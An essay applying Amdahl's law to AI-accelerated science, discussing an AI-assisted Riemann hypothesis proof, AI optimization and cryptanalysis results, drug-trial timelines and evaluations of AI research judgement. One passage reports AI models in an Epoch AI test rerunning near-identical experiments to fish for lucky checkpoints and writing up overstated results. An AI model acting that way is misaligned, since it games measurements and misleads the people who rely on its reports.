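In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less than people tend to expect. If that part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten months, five for thinking and five for experiments. Infinitely fast thought would only double the pace, because the experiments would still take five months. If thinking took nine of the ten months, infinitely fast thought would make the project ten times as fast.

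| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 4% of that went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Spending does not directly measure time, but these shares help to explain why even von Neumann could not finish the project quickly. A cleverer physicist might have designed better plants, but workers would still have had to build them.

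The formula treats the amount of experimental work as fixed. Better thinking might reduce it, by finding experiments that answer more questions or by making some experiments unnecessary. The pace could then rise above the limits in the table.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Pure mathematics is almost all thinking, so it is a good place to look for room above human ability without the limits that experiments impose. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

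The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. It took a day to confirm, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and found the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". To handle a sum of X terms, Claude proposed applying a known transformation √X times in a row, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

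Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of them by the end of the year. The forecast date on Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. The people who knew the field best had badly misjudged what a machine could do, as had the professional poker players who met Libratus.

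The Riemann hypothesis was like Grace's problem of difficulty ten, which nobody in society could solve. But Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis together after months of expert-guided work. Their argument also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a number theorist cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

The proof's length suggests that some of the room above human ability may be in stamina as much as in ideas. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 68 years to write at ten pages a day. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly. If they can cut it to a few hundred pages, people could have written it, and they lacked the ideas rather than the stamina.

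Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on a proof, without AI. Another mathematician made the 940-page draft public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, people were closer to a proof than 167 years of failure suggested.

AI has now produced major results in every area of mathematics, many of them on questions that the mathematician Gil Kalai had posed or studied himself, he writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). This breadth makes it harder to attribute AI's success to a lucky match between one problem and a machine's strengths. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, most of which had needed only a single prompt each.

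### Optimization and codebreaking

Two of the November results concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. The allowed plans form a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each quantity in the plan. Each limit can form one face, and if there is a best plan, it is usually at a corner. The oldest standard method moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan.

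*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, by Huiberts, gives the history of research into how long such a walk must be. In the early days of the subject, Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough to connect two corners of a solid with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a solid that needs about 5% more. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would always be enough, and they disagreed about the likely answer. OpenAI's proof shows that no polynomial is always enough.

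The second result is a method for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of quantities and limits, but not on how many digits the data contain. Huiberts calls this and the Hirsch problem the two big open problems in optimization. The Hirsch result puts a ceiling on methods that walk along the edges, since none of them can be fast on every problem, however well it chooses its route. The second result shows that this ceiling does not apply to linear programming as a whole.

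Neither result necessarily saves much time. Ordinary software already solves most practical linear programs quickly, so a proof far beyond what people had managed may bring little real-world gain.

Codebreaking also depends mostly on thought, so greater skill can directly improve results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

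Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut that work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times less. Experts had therefore missed a serious weakness during two years of review, though it is unclear how many hours they had spent on HAWK in particular. Nobody had yet put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

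Mathematics and codebreaking don't need a laboratory, and a computer can tell quickly and with certainty whether an attempt has worked, so an AI system can practise on a huge number of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both could be right, because many scientific questions have definite answers that take years to obtain.

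### Where experiments set the pace

Scientists already seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

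These are the scientists' own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI. But the pattern fits Amdahl's law. If a week's work would take a scientist 45 hours without AI, saving seven of them increases the pace by only about 18%, and most of the remaining work may be work that AI can't yet do.

Drug development shows how long testing can take. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an industry group, calculated average times in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*.

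| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: is it safe in a few people? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter the first one reach the market. Suppose finding a drug takes another five years before the trials begin. If AI made the search instant, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 10.5, a cut of only about a third.

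The process does not always take ten years, however. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the stages of testing overlapped, and 30,000 people joined the final trial. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough of them caught it within months to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups. Even then, testing took about 11 months, far longer than the design.

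Money and better organisation can remove queues and paperwork, but not every delay. A trial of a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease has to run until untreated patients get noticeably worse, which takes a year or more however clever the people or machines running it are.

### How brief would a golden age be?

Grace's other limit is that the easy discoveries run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the number of researchers in a field with the progress the field made. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in progress per researcher for crops and medicine. They estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

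We can use that estimate to put rough numbers on a golden age. Suppose AI multiplies all research effort by ten and it then stays at that level, while ideas become twice as hard to find with every 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace. The first 13 years' worth would take a little under two years, the next 13 almost four, and the 13 after that about seven and a half. After 17 years, the world would have made 43 years' worth of progress, and the pace would be back to today's.

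Such a golden age is brief by the standards of economic history, but two years in which one side made 13 years of progress could easily decide a war. Progress also might not slow to today's pace afterward. If AI systems improve AI, research effort could keep growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

Bloom and colleagues found a decline in research productivity among human researchers. Part of it may come from how much each new scientist has to learn before reaching the frontier, which is less of an obstacle for an AI system that has already read most of the literature. Their figures show that progress by existing methods takes more research effort than it used to, but they don't measure how much is left to discover.

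### Can better judgement replace experiments?

If experiments are slow, a system with better judgement could gain by running fewer of them. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, with values that follow a bell curve, and time to test only one. With perfect judgement, it would pick an idea about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If its judgement has a correlation of only 0.3 with the truth, its pick will average 0.46 standard deviations above. Letting AI suggest 100 ideas instead of ten would raise that figure to 0.75, while doubling the correlation to 0.6 with the original ten would raise it to 0.92.

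*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the idea behind them. If better judgement raised the overall success rate that much, from 8% to about 20%, companies would need to test about five drugs for each success instead of 13. This would save them a great deal of money, but each successful drug would still need its own trials.

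Prediction sometimes replaces the experiment altogether. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, many of which would take months or years to determine in a laboratory. Like the AI weather models, it learned from decades of past measurements. Few other parts of science have such good data, and collecting it would require the kind of experiments that prediction is meant to replace.

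People have tested this kind of judgement most directly in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt.

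The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The 24 human experts were also divided among eight problems, so the best attempt on each was the best of about three, not the best in the world. Since December 2025, leading models' efficiency at reaching a decent answer with few experiments has doubled about every three months. They are improving more slowly at reaching a very good answer, and their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months.

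An advantage of this kind raises the limit that Amdahl's law puts on how much faster thought can speed up research. If experiments take up half of research time, infinitely fast thought would make research twice as fast with the usual number of experiments, and 4.6 times as fast if the system needed only 1/2.3 as many. If experiments take up 90% of the time, the figures are 1.1 and 2.6. This assumes that running fewer experiments saves time in proportion, which may not be true when everything has to wait for one long trial.

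AI did much worse when tested on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which was apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

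Both models also reran almost identical experiments, which lets a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Both write-ups made the results sound better than they were. People need to check research like this, which takes up some of the time that faster thinking saves.

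Newer models that seemed to remember the human paper did better but still fell short of its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, the comparison favored the human paper, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and many human projects fail. No group of people received the same task and the same 3,000 hours.

When experiments are short and the score is clear, AI does much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of models. Each training run took about half an hour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents.

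Choosing a worthwhile question may be harder for AI than designing a study to answer it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic asked models which of two proposals for safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and another researcher an estimated 77%. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. Their proposals matched the broad directions well but were far off on specific approaches.

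The tests by Anthropic and by Zhong and colleagues both reward agreement with people, so neither could detect better-than-human judgement. A model would lose points for proposing a brilliant experiment that nobody ran in 2026. The only way to find out whether a model's judgement is better would be to run the experiments it proposes, which takes as long as running experiments proposed by people.

### Who gets to use a discovery

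A discovery helps its owner in a contest only if rivals don't get it too. Grace expects companies to sell most of what AI systems discover, as people now sell their work, rather than keep it to themselves. Everyone then becomes better equipped, and the discoverer gains mainly money. Anthropic's decision to publish the attack on HAWK fits that pattern, since publication helped the people responsible for security more than any attacker.

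Rivals with similar tools may also find the same things at the same time, and a lead of one day would be worth very little in most contests. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) reports a proof that came out of a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra on 15 September. The proof concerns how well someone can choose from options that arrive one at a time, when each requires an immediate decision. Two days later, just before publishing, Verdugo found that four other researchers had posted the same result with essentially the same argument.

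Secrecy can preserve a lead for much longer. British codebreakers read German messages for most of the Second World War without the German armed forces realising how much they knew. But many discoveries are useful only after something has been built. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that spies had helped it build. Production was so slow that the American stockpile held only about 13 bombs in mid-1947. An AI system that designed a better weapon would face similar delays unless it already controlled factories. A codebreaking method, by contrast, can work as soon as someone runs it on a fast enough computer.
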